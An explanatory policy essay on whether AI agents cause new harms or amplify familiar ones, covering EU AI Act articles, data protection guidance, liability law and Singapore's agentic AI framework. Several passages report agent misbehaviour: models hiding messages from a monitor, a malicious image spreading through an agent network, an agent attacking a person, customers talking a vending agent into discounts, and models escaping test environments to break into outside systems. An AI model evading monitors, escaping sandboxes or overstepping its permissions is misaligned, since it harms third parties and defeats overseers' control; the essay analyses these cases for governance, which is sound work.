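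*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent in a group of nine had to choose a service for a request. In one condition, all nine agents received the same number as part of their input, and in the other they received different numbers. The full set of numbers was identical in both conditions, and only the grouping changed. In two models, the agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but groups whose agents received different numbers wasted markedly less, presumably because copies of an agent tend to crowd into the same service when they receive the same input. Drivers who hear the same traffic report also crowd onto the same roads, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents crowd together more than people do.

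Copying can also help an attack spread. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which a single malicious image compromised a network of up to one million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, for instance, it reaches a million in 20 rounds and two million in 21. This amplifies a familiar harm on a large scale, since computer worms already spread in much the same way.

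The evidence on hidden communication is about ability. In a test by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable monitor would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Because the researchers told the models to hide a message, the test doesn't measure how often agents would do so unprompted or whether anyone would be harmed.

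Speed is the least tested of the three. None of Srinivasan et al., Paliskara et al. or Shapira et al. varied how fast their agents acted. The main evidence that speed makes group failures worse comes from older trading programs. Researchers could test the effect of speed by adding a pause after each action, long enough for a person to step in, and measuring how much harm the group still does.

Emergent agency comes closest of the seven risk factors to a new kind of harm. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each filter posts or increase engagement, but together shift the political views of millions of users in a direction that nobody chose. This resembles the loss of power to uncontrolled systems that Chan and colleagues feared in 2023. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues called the idea of such collective agency speculative and said they knew of no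 case of it among advanced AI agents.

Groups of agents have been involved in serious incidents since then. Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm that hijacked a public wiki in 2026. Hijacking a website is a familiar harm, though, and they don't discuss whether a single agent with the same task would have done it too.

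## Whether the answer changes law and risk management

Courts decide who has to pay or go to prison after harm happens, while safety rules make companies look for dangers and guard against them beforehand. If agents cause new kinds of harm, courts might not recognise victims' injuries, and lawmakers would have to create a remedy. If only the causes are new, victims can use existing remedies, but companies may be guarding against the wrong causes.

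If a guest of the booking firm arrives to find no room, the firm hasn't provided what the guest paid for, so the guest can demand a refund whether an agent, a script or a clerk deleted the booking. Safety rules depend much more on the cause. If a rule only required the firm to check its software before installing it, the check would miss a command that the agent composed months later.

### An agent without a fixed purpose

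The main argument for separate rules concerns Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, Fina argues that Article 9 assumes that the system has a defined purpose, that people can misuse it only in a limited number of foreseeable ways, and that the range of possible harms is manageable.

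All three are reasonable for a program that only ranks applicants, but much less so for a general-purpose agent, which might both rank applicants and pay invoices. Its developer can't list everything customers will ask it to do, let alone everything that could go wrong.

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, describes how customers talked Anthropic's model Claude into steep discounts when it ran an office vending machine. An improved version later ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used. That is probably true of the methods, but anyone could have predicted that customers would try to get things cheaply. A limit on discounts would have reduced the losses even if no one had foreseen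 the specific methods. Article 9 may therefore work better for agents than Fina suggests, if developers can foresee the kind of misuse.

Gardhouse and her co-authors also identify problems in the wording of the Act:

| Provision | What it requires | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems manage risks throughout the system's life | It covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce |
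| Article 14 | People can oversee a high-risk system and halt it in a safe state | Some actions are irreversible, and the firm using the system need not adopt every oversight measure the developer specifies |
| Article 15 | High-risk systems are accurate, robust and consistent | Many tasks have no single correct result, such as sharing out scarce housing assistance |
| Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks | Some failures appear only in new situations or when several agents interact |

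The limit in Article 9 matters because much of the danger from an agent depends on the firm that uses it. That firm chooses the agent's tools and permissions, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the firm's duties on performance amount to little more than keeping logs and monitoring. A developer can make an agent more cautious about stray access tokens, like the one at PocketOS, but can't remove them from its customers' files.

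Fina instead proposes a framework that scores each risk on an agent's autonomy, its power to affect the world, the complexity of its goals and the breadth of its skills. The example is an agent that simulates a person and forms relationships with users, who may become emotionally attached to it and withdraw from real people. Fina rates this risk as high, or medium if the agent discloses that it is a computer program and limits how deep the relationship can become.

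The example is weak evidence that agents cause new harms that need separate rules. Microsoft lists such "parasocial relationships" as an existing failure, and researchers coined the term in the 1950s for television viewers' attachment to performers. Both safeguards would also suit a chatbot. The framework adds a way to examine how an agent's properties make a known harm worse.

The European Commission has partly answered the objection about purpose. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A general-purpose agent without these exclusions would therefore face the Act's strictest duties instead of escaping them. Classification may still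 be difficult, as it was before agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses.

Nobody has yet enforced Article 9 against an agent. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the claim that these duties will fail for agents is still a prediction.

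### Laws that apply whatever the tool

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems by their function, so that the law doesn't need a new definition for every design. They write that the properties of agents "amplify specific regulatory risks" that existing law addresses in principle.

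Under this approach, a firm works out its duties from where the agent operates, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that answers customers' questions must follow the AI Act's transparency rules, and data protection law applies if it looks up their orders. If the same firm uses an agent to rank job applicants, the agent becomes a high-risk system, and the rules on automated decisions about people may also apply. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply if an agent writes code for products sold in the EU. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise developers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions and data flows, every system it connects to and everyone it affects.

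They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. As they read it, the Act would keep such an agent off the market until its developer could trace the changes, so the finding doesn't show a gap in the law, although people sometimes cite findings like this as one. However, in early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, which left companies to interpret the requirements themselves.

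Data protection authorities have gone further in explaining how their rules apply. In July 2026, France's data protection authority (CNIL) and a French council on digital technology (CIANum) published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. They write that agents amplify risks to cybersecurity and personal data, weaken users' control over where their data go, and raise questions about how to apply data protection law. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the note discusses how an agent's lasting memory could affect existing principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary and not keeping data too long.

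CNIL and CIANum also call agents a "rupture" in how data are processed and circulated. This is consistent with the claim that agents amplify familiar harms if the rupture is in how those harms are caused. A patient whose diagnosis reaches an employer suffers a familiar loss of privacy, even if the diagnosis passed through several agents.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents for companies that process personal data under the EU's existing regulation, the GDPR. The guidance runs to 81 pages, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so applying an old law to agents can evidently require a lot of explanation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats the duties in the GDPR and the AI Act as useful anchors but not as "compliance mechanisms by themselves". For example, the GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it handled data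 properly, but the company still has to build the logs that would show which agent sent a customer's address to whom.

### Who pays and who is guilty

A person who sues for negligence generally has to identify a harm, show who was responsible, and prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, Interface expects existing law in Europe and the United States to apply to agents, but each of these steps to become harder as agents become more autonomous. An agent's model, tools and settings may come from different companies, and its actions may be hard to foresee. Interface acknowledges that many of these problems already affect other AI systems and even ordinary software.

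Agents can also make harm easier to prove. If an agent buys the wrong ticket, the charge appears on a bank statement, whereas a chatbot's false answer may mislead someone without causing an obvious loss.

British lawmakers responded to a new cause of an old harm when they wrote the law on self-driving vehicles. When a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how it drives, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. Insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash. Crashes cause the same injuries as before, but the law changed because the person in the driver's seat no longer controls the car.

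Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, with developers bearing more of the liability as the level rises. The comparison with cars has limits because an agent's operator can often change its tools, permissions and instructions in a few minutes, whereas someone in a self-driving car may have no effective control over its driving. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have required approval for every post and chose not to. Moving liability to the developer just because the agent acted autonomously would leave such an operator with too little liability.

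Criminal law is harder to apply because it often depends on what somebody intended. Robert Tappan Morris, the graduate student who released the Morris worm, had not meant to cause so much damage. A US court still convicted him under a law against unauthorised access to computers, and an appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. The law worked well for a new tool because a person had intended the access. If an agent breaks into a computer while doing an innocent errand, there may be nobody who intended it to do so. The computer's owner could still sue someone for carelessness, but a prosecutor might have nobody to charge with the break-in.

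### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. The framework distinguishes causes from risks more clearly than most documents do. It describes an agent's new components, such as planning, tools and the protocols that connect agents, as new sources of risk, but says the "risks themselves are familiar." An agent inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models, though they appear in different ways. For example, a model that makes things up might make up a tool or a plan.

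IMDA lists five harmful outcomes:

- **Erroneous actions**, such as making a medical appointment for the wrong date.
- **Unauthorised actions**, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires.
- **Biased or unfair actions**, such as favouring some suppliers over others.
- **Data breaches**, whether an attacker causes them or the agent fails to recognise that information is sensitive.
- **Disruption to connected systems**, such as deleting a company's live code.

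People did all of these things before there were agents. Some of the entries are also closer to failure modes than to harms. IMDA partly acknowledges this when it notes that the result of an erroneous action depends on the action. A wrong date, for example, might waste an hour of a patient's time or delay cancer treatment.

Other descriptions of the framework are less careful. IMDA's own summary refers to "new risks" from agents' access to data and their ability to change things, where it presumably means new sources of risk. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy, gives unauthorised and erroneous actions as examples of "potential new risks". *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, goes further and describes all five outcomes as unique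 to agentic AI, including data breaches, which companies suffered long before they used AI.

The controls that IMDA recommends depend much less on this wording. The framework builds on one from 2020 and adds measures for the ways in which agents differ from simpler AI applications:

| What is different about agents | What IMDA recommends |
|---|---|
| They can change other systems | Give them only the tools and data that the task needs, and prepare a way to take them offline |
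| They choose their own steps | Set fixed procedures for routine work, and test whether they use tools correctly and follow policy |
| They may act for several people or start other agents | Give each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department where necessary |
| A user could use one to get around limits on access | Don't let users give an agent more permissions than they have themselves |
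| People come to trust them and stop checking | Require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, keep the requests short, and audit the approvals |
| Testers can't anticipate everything they will do | Introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them |

Each control addresses a cause, and several are much older than agents. Companies have long limited what employees can open or delete. Applying such limits to agents makes sense if agents cause familiar damage in a new way, but it would be a strange response to a wholly new harm. With these controls, the booking firm's agent would not have had permission to delete live data, or if it had, somebody would have had to approve the deletion.

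IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026. A later text of the framework has a separate section on systemic and multi-agent risks, which the January version covered under sources of risk. In that section's example, an agent invents an inventory figure and other agents order too much or too little because of it.

IMDA tells organisations to add these controls to the ones they already use for software and language models. The existing controls still matter because a list written only for agents can leave out ordinary problems. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, leaves out risks that agents merely inherit from their models. If the booking firm treated the report's ten principles as a complete checklist, it might have no control for an agent that insults a guest in an email, as a chatbot might. The report also describes practices for groups of agents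 and for their suppliers as less settled than the rest, so a firm could follow the guidance closely and still have weak protection where agents differ most from chatbots.

### Two escapes from test environments

The first serious attempt to enforce the AI Act over agents' behaviour concerns incidents that happened before any customer was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Breaking into other people's computers is a familiar harm, but it is unusual for the intruder to be a product under test.

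*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

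The legal doubt is about when the AI Act applies rather than about agents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The exemption, as adopted in 2024, also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But a model's escape from a laboratory doesn't clearly count as such testing, because nobody meant to conduct a real-world test.

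An exemption for research makes sense if a system can't do much damage before its release. That assumption was safe for a program that only wrote text for researchers, but not for an agent that can get onto the internet. A new cause may therefore have exposed a gap in the law, even though the injury is an ordinary break-in. If the Commission loses on this point, the EU could narrow the exemption without defining a new kind of harm. If it wins, the result would show that existing law can apply to agents before their release, but not that the law would have prevented the attacks.

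### The costs of each mistake

If lawmakers mistake an old harm for a new one, they may write special rules for agents that duplicate or displace rules that work. If an agent rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she can already complain of discrimination. Under a separate law on discrimination by agents, she might first have to prove that the software was an agent, and definitions differ on whether a system that asks permission counts as one. An employer could add an approval button that staff click without reviewing the decision, then argue that the special law no longer applied.

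A company can make the same mistake. If its managers believe that only agents cause data breaches, they might buy a product that monitors agents but leave customer records unencrypted on an old server.

If people instead mistake a new cause for an old one, they may not add the controls it requires. A firm that files a wrong deletion under "model errors" might keep testing whether its agent gives correct answers and never check what the agent can delete. A hospital might test nine coding agents separately and miss the harm their program causes when nobody is responsible for the whole. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that the main AI rules predate the wide use of agents, which is a reason to look for such gaps even where the harms are familiar.

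An extra control is worth buying if it saves more than it costs on average, whether or not the harm is new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the booking firm could pay €500 a year for a filter that blocks deletions on the live database. Without the filter, there is a 5% chance each year that the agent deletes the records, and a 20% chance that the backups then fail, which would cost the firm €100,000. The filter saves an average of €1,000 a year (0.05 × 0.2 × €100,000), so the firm should buy it. If the backups failed only 5% of the time, the filter would save €250 a year and wouldn't be worth the money. To do this calculation, the firm has to estimate how likely its existing safeguards are to fail, and labelling the harm "novel" or "amplified" doesn't give it that estimate.

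The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. A company can remove an unnecessary filter in an afternoon, but it may never recover lost records, so it makes sense to add inexpensive controls before settling whether a risk is new. A statute is much harder to undo, and its definition of an agent could be out of date within a year or two. Guidance can change faster. IMDA revised its framework after four months. The EU's Code of Practice took nine months to write and already calls for developers to test their models as parts of larger systems with tools.

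This favours updating controls quickly and leaving the law on damage alone until somebody suffers an injury that the law doesn't recognise. That policy would work badly for the harm that Chan and colleagues feared, in which people lose power to systems that no group controls. By the time a clear case appeared, people might no longer be able to pass or enforce a law against it.
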